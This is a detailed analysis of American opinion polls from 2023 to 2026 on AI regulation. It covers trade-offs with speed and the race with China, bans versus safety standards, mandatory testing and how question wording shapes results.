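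A July 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way and the polling firm GBAO points the same way. Whittaker reports that 55% of people who used AI daily had a favourable view of it, compared with 31% of all voters, and that 57% of daily users expected it to have a positive effect on society. Yet only 3% of daily users thought AI needed no regulation, compared with 5% of occasional users and 6% of people who didn't use AI. The differences between the three groups are too small to mean anything, but daily users clearly didn't oppose regulation as a group. Some of those who favoured regulation may have wanted very little, such as labels on fake videos.

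General support for regulation doesn't explain the results either. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,257 likely voters in November 2025. It found that 68% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21% that it would regulate AI too much. The same voters split 44% to 45% on regulation of business in general.

The contrast is sharpest among Republicans, 62% of whom worried about too little regulation of AI, while 25% worried about too little regulation of business as a whole. Many people who usually expect rules to do more harm than good seem to make an exception for AI. They may think that AI is unusually dangerous, or that rules would harm this industry less than others. Only the second explanation would mean that they think rules are compatible with AI development.

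### Questions that leave room for "both"

A few pollsters have let people favour both safety and progress. In the Third Way poll, 76% agreed that the country needs national standards that protect against harm while maintaining American leadership in AI. Of these surveys, this one probably comes closest to measuring support for the idea that the two are compatible.

It's weak evidence, though. Respondents only had to agree with a statement, a format that encourages people to say yes whatever their view. The statement also combined two popular goals, and respondents weren't asked whether both were achievable. Someone who thinks standards would make the country lose its lead could still agree with it as an aspiration. Whittaker also says that voters preferred a middle path when they could choose between competing approaches, and would accept some loss of speed and innovation for stronger protection.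 That conclusion would suit a centre-left think tank, but it is consistent with the other polls.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more demanding method called a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, each judged nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals' features varied at random, which let the researchers infer from people's choices how much each feature mattered. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI. The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would develop them and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

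Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Across all the countries, people chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals by 12 percentage points, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. Both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, which shrinks the gap. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The preference for safety in the United States was among the strongest of any country in the poll.

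That is far closer than 80% to 9%, for two reasons. Someone with a mild preference for safety could still pick an innovation proposal because they liked its other features. Choosing innovation also didn't mean accepting fewer rules or more risk, whereas in the polls in the table it did.

The ratings are more informative here because respondents could score both proposals highly. Safety and innovation proposals each averaged above 4, the midpoint of the scale. So people preferred safety when they had to choose, but on average they also supported regulation that promotes innovation. Someone who saw only the forced choices could easily conclude, wrongly, that people opposed the innovation proposals. The experiment has limited bearing on frontier AI because it dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and no proposal combined safety with innovation.

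Polls that ask directly whether safety rules would slow AI development are hard to find. All five trade-off polls presented the slowdown as a premise and did not ask whether respondents believed it. A pollster could ask, "If the government required independent safety tests for the most powerful AI models, would American companies develop AI faster, more slowly, or at about the same speed?" Supporters of the tests who answered "faster" or "about the same" would be those who think the country can have the tests without slowing development, while those who answered "more slowly" would be those willing to accept the delay.

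## Polls in which rules may cost the lead over China

President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, a former White House chief AI adviser, have all argued that AI regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Many people would mind that more than a delay, the only drawback of rules in the Gallup question. Several pollsters have asked directly about losing the lead.

Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off on April 3–7, 2026. Swartz reports that a majority chose stricter rules for AI even if the United States might then lose its lead to China. His article gives no percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans chose the rules than rejected them.

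In the firm's March 2025 survey, a majority in every party preferred stricter rules even if those rules made American companies less competitive globally. Swartz doesn't claim a Republican majority for 2026. The mention of China may have reduced support among some Republicans, or they may have changed their minds during a year when the Trump administration campaigned against state AI laws.

In March 2025, most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow down China's AI development, but they disagreed about whether current policies were slowing it. Swartz concludes that voters care about both safety and the lead over China, and that most pick safety when they have to choose.

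### The Politico Poll of September 2026

Five months later, a poll for the news outlet Politico produced a much closer result. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online on September 13–15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Politico described this combined 63% as seeing a real possibility of it.

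Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that the same respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Many of them, especially Trump's voters, also prioritised a lead over China and other countries. Goddard gives no percentages for the split.

Politico also asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it because of the benefits. As news outlets reported it, this question didn't mention any other country. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also gives the share of each candidate's 2024 voters who wanted development to continue.

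| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Harris and Trump voters were only 10 points apart on the risk, but they disagreed much more about what to do. Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by 4, so Trump voters were almost evenly divided even though the question didn't mention China. Among all adults, the pause led by 17 points, a lead that would disappear if about 9% of respondents switched sides. Politico could therefore have found a split on falling behind China even if the great majority of people gave the same answer to both questions.

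### Why Change Research and Politico got different results

The date probably doesn't explain why people were less willing to slow down in the Politico Poll. In the week before the poll, an Anthropic researcher quit and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei then called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. News like this should have made people more willing to slow down.

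In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 76% said safety was their top priority in AI and 12% said innovation. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety and 18% chose innovation.

The difference in samples doesn't explain much. Politico's sample included adults who aren't registered to vote, and they tend to be younger. Younger Americans care less about leading the world in AI, so including them should have made the sample more willing to fall behind.

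The wording is a better explanation. Change Research asked about rules, and Politico asked about slowing down. Change Research's question presented losing the lead only as a possibility, so respondents could choose strict rules and still expect American companies to comply and stay ahead. Agreeing to slow down, however, means accepting a delay. Politico also seems to have asked whether falling behind was acceptable, while Change Research asked people to choose between two options. Someone who found both a dangerous technology and a Chinese lead unacceptable could still pick rules if made to choose.

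An earlier round of the Politico Poll supports this explanation. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in May, reports that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles. Most Trump voters accepted some kind of rule in May, although they split 44% to 40% on a pause in September.

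### Six questions that name China

The pollster Scott Rasmussen surveyed 1,000 registered voters online for Napolitan News Service (2026) on March 9–10, 2026. He asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Of those surveyed, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and 23% weren't sure.

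In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations".

Among people who picked a side, 57% in Rasmussen's poll were more worried about limited regulation, while 81% in Fox's chose careful development. Rasmussen's larger share of unsure voters therefore isn't the main reason for the gap between the polls.

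Rasmussen presented losing the lead to China as a possible result of strict regulation, so respondents who chose regulation had to accept that possibility. Fox linked the lead to speed but didn't say that careful development would lose it, so respondents who thought the United States could be careful and stay ahead could comfortably choose care. The Fox question also didn't mention regulation, and "careful" is a more attractive word than "strict". Fox's 80% result therefore shows that voters don't want policy to put the race first, but it isn't evidence that they would give up the lead.

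In late June 2024, the advocacy group AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,040 Americans and gave the results to TIME magazine. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to impose "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" so that no country could build a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

In July, AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people whether Trump, if he won a second term, should prioritise keeping the country ahead of China on AI or keeping Americans safe from it. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that safety led by 15 points. The same share of Trump's and Biden's voters, 48%, chose safety.

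| Poll | Rules or caution | Speed or the lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2024 | Enforce safety restrictions and testing to stop any country from building powerful AI | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| AIPI, July 2024 | Keep Americans safe from AI | Keep the United States ahead of China on AI | Safety ahead by 15 points |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to address risks within the country | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations | 80% to 19% |
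| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | No such rules, and a better chance of keeping the lead | Majority for rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slow down to reduce the risk to humanity, and perhaps fall behind | Don't slow down | Split |

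No pollster in the table found a clear majority for prioritizing speed or the lead. But the results are closest where the cautious answer explicitly includes the possibility that a rival may get ahead. Change Research may be an exception, depending on the size of its majority.

### Questions in which China is a reason for rules

Poll questions can also present rules as protection against rivals such as China. In another question in the June 2024 poll, AIPI described the "careful controlled approach" as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The alternative was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Careful control was supported by 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans, but voters who fear China had a good reason to choose it, so the result is little evidence of whether voters would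 trade security for safety rules.

Besides its question on safety and China, AIPI's July 2024 poll asked people to choose between more secure models, which would protect against Chinese competition, and less secure models, which might protect free speech. This time respondents favoured keeping advanced AI from China by 43 points. Robertson calls this a slightly different version of the same question, and someone could easily cite the pair as proof that a small rewording reverses public opinion.

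The change was substantial, though, because AIPI had replaced safety with free speech as the alternative to beating China. A voter can rank safety above beating China and beating China above open models, so the two results are consistent. They show that a figure for how much people care about China means little unless we know what they were weighing it against.

Advocates of regulation have learned to appeal to national security. In ARI (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 85% supported and 7% opposed independent audits to verify that advanced AI systems are secure and "do not pose major national security risks". The question doesn't mention any drawbacks, and few Republicans would want to oppose national security. Still, these audits are much like the requirements that critics say would hold American companies back, so Republican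 voters evidently don't think such requirements inherently help China.

AIPI (2026) polled 2,830 likely voters in January 2026. They preferred keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage to giving developers the freedom to innovate, by 69% to 21%. The margin was 78% to 15% among Republicans and 62% to 27% among Democrats. Republicans are usually more reluctant than Democrats to regulate AI, but they were more willing to put developers' freedom second for a strategic reason. The more popular option is double-barrelled, since someone might want the advantage without wanting restrictions on who gets the technology.

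### Who cares about the lead

Concern about US leadership in AI varies a lot by party. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. In the Democratic group, 29% said it was not too important or not important at all, compared with 14% in the Republican group.

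Pew also asked which country is more advanced, and 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Even among Republicans, more said China (30%) than the United States (17%).

Change Research's question presupposed an American lead, but few Americans in Pew's survey believed the United States was ahead. This makes answers to any question about losing the lead harder to interpret. Someone who believes China is already ahead might choose rules because there is no lead to lose, or might want to drop them in order to catch up.

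Mentioning China may also bring in feelings that have little to do with AI. In spring 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 adults on a panel weighted to represent the country. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, after controlling for sex, education and age. Familiarity made no such difference to how much they would mind China leading. RAND infers that people want to lead largely because of AI's promise, while their worry about China reflects the wider rivalry. If so, "even if the United States loses its lead" and "even if China takes the lead" are different questions, and the second should also get a reaction from people who dislike China but don't care much about AI.

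Fathom's *Polling Report Summary July 2024* (2024) found very high concern about the race with China, but people ranked it below other priorities for AI. The summary notes that foreign affairs rarely rank highly in polls outside wartime.

### Older voters and the two Fox polls

The age pattern in the two Fox News polls is the clearest sign that mentioning China changes some people's answers. Both polls split 80% to 19%, although only one question mentioned China. But the age groups that were more likely to give the majority answer in one poll were less likely to give it in the other.

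*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, when the option for faster development was about staying ahead of China, voters under 30 leaned more towards caution and voters aged 65 and over leaned more towards speed. In May 2026, when the question set innovation against the public interest, the oldest voters were the most cautious and the youngest were the least cautious.

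That result fits Pew's finding that older Americans care the most about leading. Older voters may accept slower innovation but not a Chinese win, while younger voters who like new technology may not care about the race. The result also weakens the argument that older people's caution shows they see no conflict between rules and leadership, since some seem to see one when a pollster raises it.

The evidence has limits. Balara doesn't give the December percentages by age, and a majority in every group still chose care. Fox reports results for groups as small as 100 voters, and those figures can be off by nearly ten points. The questions also differed in other ways besides the mention of China. But a reversal is less likely to be due to chance than a small shift in one direction.

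### People who want both

Most Americans want both oversight and leadership when asked about each separately. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) analyse the same RAND survey in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how important it was for a body such as the government or a non-profit to oversee AI systems that match or surpass human abilities and check that they are safe. They rated the importance of American leadership on the same scale.

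Among adults, 78% rated oversight 6 or higher and 48% gave it the maximum of 10. For leadership, 72% gave a 6 or higher and 37% gave a 10. So at least 50% of adults (78 + 72 − 100) rated both 6 or higher, which means at least 69% of those who rated leadership 6 or higher (50 out of 72) also rated oversight 6 or higher. This is consistent with the overlap in the 2025 Gallup survey between the 80% who chose rules and the 79% who called an American lead important. The RAND question is more specific about which AI systems it covers.

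However, respondents could rate everything 10 without giving anything up. The survey also had no question about what they would do if oversight threatened the lead.

### Does the mention of China create the conflict?

AIPI's January 2026 survey ended with questions about two bills. One would require companies to test their most powerful systems before release, and opponents warned of slower innovation and too much government control. Respondents supported it 76% to 10%. The other would reduce the liability of companies that tested voluntarily and passed, and opponents warned that it could "slow American AI development and let China get ahead". Support was 18 points lower, at 58% to 23%. Because the bills themselves also differed, this gap may not reflect the effect of the China warning alone.

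The drop in support more likely came from the bill itself, which shields companies from lawsuits, than from the warning about China. In the same survey, 68% wanted to hold AI companies legally responsible when their models are used to cause serious harm. If the warning had caused the drop, support should have fallen most among Republicans, since they care more about leading. It fell by 17 points among Republicans and 19 among Democrats, and opposition rose more among Democrats.

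So the evidence comes from comparisons between different polls, and it is too mixed to put a number on the effect.

Mentioning China probably creates a conflict for a minority who would otherwise readily support rules, and that minority is older and more Republican than average. Most people either don't believe rules would end the lead over China or would accept losing it, and the polls can't separate these two groups. The conflict is sharper when pollsters ask about slowing AI development, because respondents can no longer hope that companies will obey the rules and stay ahead.

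A pollster could measure the effect of mentioning China by asking everyone about the same testing rule and giving a random half an added sentence saying the rule might endanger the US lead over China. With 1,000 people in each half, and support of 80% without the sentence and 70% with it, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 4 points.

### Slowing down together

None of the six questions in the table gives respondents the option of asking China to follow the same rules. An agreement for both countries to slow down is one way to avoid the conflict between the rules and the lead, because the United States could then have both.

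Americans are divided over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% favored coordination and 49% preferred that the country act independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.

Sargent and colleagues found more interest in shared control when they asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

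The researchers then estimated how people's other views, rated from 0 to 10, predicted their odds of choosing each arrangement over "none of the above". Each additional point on the importance of monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23% (log-odds coefficient 0.208). Concern about Chinese leadership did not significantly predict choosing a partnership (coefficient −0.046), but each additional point raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%.

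People who worry about China therefore seem to want Americans in charge, and Republicans, who care most about the lead, mostly prefer that the US act alone. An agreement with China would resolve the conflict between having rules and keeping the lead, but it appeals least to the voters most likely to feel that conflict.

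## The AI Policy Institute poll of June 2026, which changes the alternative

In most of the polls that made people weigh rules against something else, the alternative was faster development or a lead over China. Rules were the closest option for anyone who wanted companies to stop building more powerful AI, so the 80% who chose rules in the Gallup poll could include many people who would have preferred a halt. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) offered that option in June 2026, when it asked voters to choose between safety standards, a ban and no regulation, two at a time.

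AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, using opt-in web panels from the supplier Cint. It gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and it reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of about 540 people would have the same margin, so weighting reduced the poll's effective sample size by almost half.

The pollster, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), has a stake in the results. TIME has described it as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, and in an earlier press release, *New Poll*, AIPI described its core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI and wants regulation. AIPI now calls itself an independent research organisation, but its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate lobbying group, the AI Policy Network.

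The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) publishes its full question wording, so readers can judge the questions. In 2023 it also paid YouGov to repeat some of them, and AIPI reports that the results were close. Because YouGov used identical wording, the comparison tests AIPI's panels but not whether its questions are fair.

### Standards, a ban or no regulation

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes the three options roughly as follows:

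- **No regulation:** AI systems face no requirements. Users bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and developers face no additional regulation.
- **Regulatory guardrails:** Developers must adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. These must include guardrails against extreme risks, such as people using AI to create bioweapons or AI evading human control.
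- **Ban:** Building systems more powerful than today's is illegal "for the time being", until further research proves that they would be safe.

Voters chose the guardrails, which AIPI reports as "mandatory standards", over no regulation by 78% to 8% and over a ban by 66% to 21%. When guardrails weren't an option, they chose the ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was standards rather than no regulation. The same people answered both questions, so at least two-thirds of those who picked the ban over no regulation (42 out of 63) didn't pick it over standards. Some of them may have become unsure, but at least 29% of all voters (63 + 66 − 100) must have preferred a ban to no regulation and standards to a ban. Much of the support for a ban seems to be a rejection of unregulated development, which is also how AIPI interprets the result.

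AIPI never asked voters to choose among all three options at once, but standards would probably have won that question too. At least 44% of voters (78 + 66 − 100) chose standards over both alternatives. At most 21% could have ranked the ban first, and at most 8% could have ranked no regulation first.

The 44% also helps with the worry about the Gallup poll, because more than half of the people who chose standards over no regulation (at least 44 out of 78) also chose them over a ban. For most supporters, then, the standards weren't a substitute for a halt. Companies that met the standards could keep building more powerful models. This is some of the better evidence that most voters want regulated development to continue, although none of the three questions mentioned how fast it would go.

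The 63% support for a ban would still be the relevant number if lawmakers had to choose between a ban and no rules. But by June 2026 the United States already had some state laws and a voluntary federal testing scheme, so neither option described the existing situation.

The 63% who chose the ban also differed in how firmly they supported it. According to AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 63% of voters with a college degree and 63% of those without one chose the ban over no regulation. When the alternative was standards, 13% of graduates chose the ban, compared with 25% of non-graduates. The party difference was smaller on that question, with 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans choosing the ban. Even Republicans preferred a ban to no regulation, by 56% to 24%.

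### What voters may have understood by a ban

The comparison is valid only if the ban was the same in both questions, and it nearly was. In one question, research had to prove that "these systems" would be safe, and in the other, "these more powerful models". The ban was also listed second in one question and first in the other. These differences are far too small to explain a 42-point drop.

The ban was mild, though, because it was temporary and companies could end it by showing that their systems were safe. A permanent ban would probably get less support. In an October 2025 survey described in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while another 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable.

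The standards could, however, be very strict. If developers don't know how to stop a more powerful model from evading human control, a law requiring them to do so would keep that model off the market, much as a ban would. Earlier in the June questionnaire, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Since 66% chose standards over a ban, at least 48% (82 + 66 − 100) must have done both. Some of them may have thought the standards included such a condition. Others may have agreed with the statement just because it sounded reasonable.

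The October 2025 survey came from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found much more support for stopping development than AIPI did. When asked about AI at the level of human experts, 40% of 2,000 adults wanted development halted until it was proven safe and controllable, 17% said it should never happen, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

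That makes 57% who supported some kind of stop, compared with 21% in AIPI's poll. One reason may be that the institute described a specific and rather alarming kind of AI to respondents before asking about it. Another is that its respondents could support both regulation and a halt, because it asked about them in separate questions. In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Only a question that makes those people choose between regulation and a halt can show which they prefer.

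### Does the wording favour standards?

AIPI's wording probably raised support for the standards. Bioweapons and loss of control frighten people, and only the standards option mentioned them. The no-regulation option gave no reason for choosing it, such as cheaper products or faster medical research. "Guardrails" is also a more comforting word than "regulation" or "ban".

None of these three questions includes red tape, slower innovation or government overreach, all of which appear elsewhere in the questionnaire. They therefore don't match the AI Policy Institute's description of its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". Without a counterargument, the choice between standards and no regulation is closer to a stand-alone question than it looks, because few people would reject protection against bioweapons if it seemed to have no downside.

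The question order may have helped too. If AIPI asked the questions in the order it published them, voters read several questions about cyberattacks, bioweapons and losing control of AI before they reached the three choices.

The wording could also have tilted the choice between standards and a ban, though this effect is easier to overlook. A supporter of the ban would say that it also prevents bioweapons and loss of control, and more reliably, but AIPI's ban option mentioned neither danger. The standards option also assumed that the guardrails would work, which many supporters of a ban doubt. A fairer version would list the same dangers under both options or under neither. The 66% to 21% result would probably be closer, but the ban would have to gain more than 20 points from standards to win.

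### The Transformer poll and approval by a government board

AIPI had asked much the same three questions in January 2025, when it surveyed 1,228 Americans for Transformer, a publication that covers AI. AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) shows that the regulated option was stricter then, allowing developers to release a model only after a government oversight board had certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks.

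The AI Policy Institute asked again in January 2026, this time without the board. That poll covered ten closely contested House districts, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, so it doesn't represent the whole country.

| Choice | January 2025, with a government board | January 2026, House districts | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 73% to 7% | 81% to 8% | 78% to 8% |
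| Standards or a ban | 58% to 20% | 64% to 22% | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 48% to 18% | 62% to 20% | 63% to 17% |

Among people who picked a side, 91% chose standards over no regulation in each of the three polls. Approval by a government board is a much heavier burden than a duty to adopt safety measures, yet it made no visible difference. Voters may not mind the extra burden, but more likely they found no regulation so unattractive that the details of the rule hardly mattered. When Verasight's respondents judged each rule separately, fewer supported letting the government block a model than supported disclosure. The 73% in the Transformer poll is therefore weak evidence of support for pre-release approval in particular.

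More voters preferred a ban to no regulation in 2026 than in 2025, but much of the increase came from a fall in the share who were unsure, from 34% to 19%. Among those who picked a side, support for the ban rose only from 73% to 79%. When the alternative was standards, support for the ban stayed at about 20% throughout. So if voters became more worried about AI over those 17 months, they don't seem to have become much keener on a ban when standards were an option.

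The 2025 poll also makes question order a less likely explanation for the ban's drop in support. In its published questionnaire, voters choose between a ban and no regulation before any mention of the safety mandates, whereas in 2026 they made that choice after reading about the guardrails. The ban lost a lot of support to the regulated option in both polls.

Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* concluded that the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than let it go ahead unchecked. This overstates the result, because the ban covered only systems larger than existing ones and 48% is a plurality, not a majority.

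### Data centres

In June, AIPI gave voters a parallel set of choices about data centres in their own community. The regulated option allowed data centres but with guardrails on the AI systems in them. These guardrails could include safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| No data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% to 21% |
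| Data centres with guardrails, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 73% to 6% |
| Data centres with guardrails, or no data centres | 47% to 38% |

Support for keeping data centres out fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails, and this time the wording of the ban was identical in both questions. The data centre ban kept two-thirds of its support, whereas the ban on more powerful AI kept only a third. Many people who oppose a local data centre are presumably worried about electricity prices, water or noise, which AI safety rules don't address.

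The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, describes the 47% as "majority support", although it is less than half. The release also says that majorities in both parties would accept a data centre with guardrails, but those majorities come from the question in which the only alternative was a data centre without AI rules. When voters could refuse the data centre altogether, Republicans chose the version with guardrails by 54% to 29%, while Democrats split evenly at 44%.

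Navigator Research, another pollster, tested two replies to the argument that more data centres would create jobs and help the country compete with China. The first, that companies should build them while protecting consumers and the environment, scored a net +44. The second, that the country should slow or stop construction, scored +4. The protections in the first reply covered costs to consumers, which may be closer to what people dislike about data centres.

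### Eight questions about oversight

AIPI also reports that support for federal oversight of AI ranges from 59% to 78% across eight "framings". These are the eight questions:

| Oversight option | Alternative | Result | Argument against oversight in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% | None |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | Oppose | 71% to 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
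| Government focus on safety review | Government focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% | The need to stay ahead of foreign competitors |
| Formal review, similar to that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Required government review | Voluntary government review | 65% to 22% | None |
| A formal review process set up by executive order | Oppose | 65% to 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control |
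| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
| Testing by government experts for national security risks | Oppose | 59% to 23% | Too much government influence, slower development |

More respondents favored oversight every time, by at least five to two, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on one particular wording. The range of results can't be due only to wording, though AIPI presents it that way, because the proposals also differ. Someone could sensibly support legally required tests run by companies but oppose tests by government experts, or the reverse.

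The AI Policy Institute also says it used split-sample experiments to produce the range. But its crosstabs list 1,006 or 1,007 answers to each of the eight questions, so nearly everyone answered all of them, and there were no randomly chosen groups to compare.

The January 2025 poll comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. The AI Policy Institute first asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI developers without giving an argument against them, and 68% supported them and 9% opposed them. It then gave the same people an argument on each side, including the claim that such requirements would deter innovation, and asked about them again. Support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%. This change is small next to the 19-point range across the eight questions, though the argument's true effect could be larger because people may have wanted to be consistent with their first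 answer.

The least demanding proposal in the table had the least support. It was for testing by government experts, which the government was already doing in cooperation with companies, and it imposed no new duty on them. The share of voters who chose required government review over voluntary review was six points higher than the share who supported government testing, so at least 6% of voters must have chosen required review without saying that they supported testing. People who have doubts about both options in a forced choice may still pick one.

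Politics may be part of the explanation. Republicans supported the existing government testing more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%. Democrats were more likely to choose required review over voluntary review, by 70% to 62%. Some Democrats may like compulsory review in principle but distrust testing by the Trump administration. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) a month earlier, 76% of Republican voters supported federal testing when told that President Trump was considering it and given no argument against it.

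### Mandatory, voluntary or no testing

ARI's poll also included a direct choice between mandatory and voluntary testing, along with a third option. The firm Morning Consult ran the poll on May 8–10, 2026, and asked which approach to the oversight of advanced AI respondents preferred:

- The law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems (71%).
- Companies should voluntarily test their own systems (17%).
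- Companies should release systems without any mandatory or voluntary testing standards (12%).

These figures are for Republicans only, although ARI's results label one row "All Adults". The sample excluded people who only lean towards the party. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported this correctly. ARI also had an interest in the result, as it had written to the White House that week to recommend mandatory testing (Rocco, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*).

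ARI's result is similar to AIPI's after adjusting for a difference in the answer options. Among Republicans in the AIPI poll, 62% preferred required review, 24% preferred voluntary review and 14% were unsure. ARI's question had no "not sure" option. Excluding AIPI's unsure Republicans gives 72% for required review and 28% for voluntary review, compared with ARI's 71% for mandatory testing and 29% for its other two options combined.

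So adding "no testing" as an option doesn't seem to have taken support away from mandatory testing. It probably divided the people who didn't want a mandate. The match between the two polls could be partly coincidence, because AIPI asked about government review and ARI asked about independent testing.

ARI's question also suggests that people don't just choose whatever looks moderate. In AIPI's poll, standards were the middle position between a ban and no regulation, and they won. The middle position in ARI's list was voluntary testing, which leaves the decision to companies, and only 17% chose it. Republicans seem to have cared about whether someone would make companies run the tests.

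A list of options can still create a majority that would not exist otherwise. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asked Republicans which statement best described how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines, 41% said the government must approve systems as safe before release, and 9% said "neither". Someone could add the first two figures and report that 91% of Republicans want the government to vet risky AI before release.

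But 29% of the same people had just preferred voluntary testing or no testing at all. So at least 20% of respondents (29 − 9) rejected a testing mandate in one question and picked a form of government vetting in the other. The word "risky" may have persuaded some of them. Others, offered two kinds of government review and a bare "neither", probably picked the review they disliked less.

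## The six-month pause of 2023, asked about in different words

The AI Policy Institute and ARI got different answers in 2026 by changing which options people could choose from. In an early split-sample experiment in April 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked every group about the same proposal, a six-month pause on some AI development, and changed only the information that came before the question. Support differed little between the groups.

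In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter asking AI companies to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause would have been voluntary, and no leading company adopted it.

On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the idea. It found 69% in support, including 41% who strongly supported it, and 13% opposed. But the question had mentioned the letter and its signatories' fears without giving an opposing view. After feedback on social media and from journalists, YouGov ran a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel on April 7–11 and randomly gave each person one of three versions:

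- **No context:** Respondents said only whether they supported or opposed "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".
- **Letter only:** The same question, after a sentence saying that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed a letter. They wanted a worldwide halt of at least six months to "development of certain large-scale AI systems", citing "profound risks to society and humanity". This was the wording from April 3.
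- **Both sides:** The letter version, plus a sentence saying that critics thought the letter overstated the risks. They also thought it threatened work that could "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society".

| Version | Support | Oppose | Share in support among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only, April 3 | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| No context, April 7–11 | 57% | 22% | 72% |
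| Letter only, April 7–11 | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| Both sides, April 7–11 | 60% | 20% | 75% |

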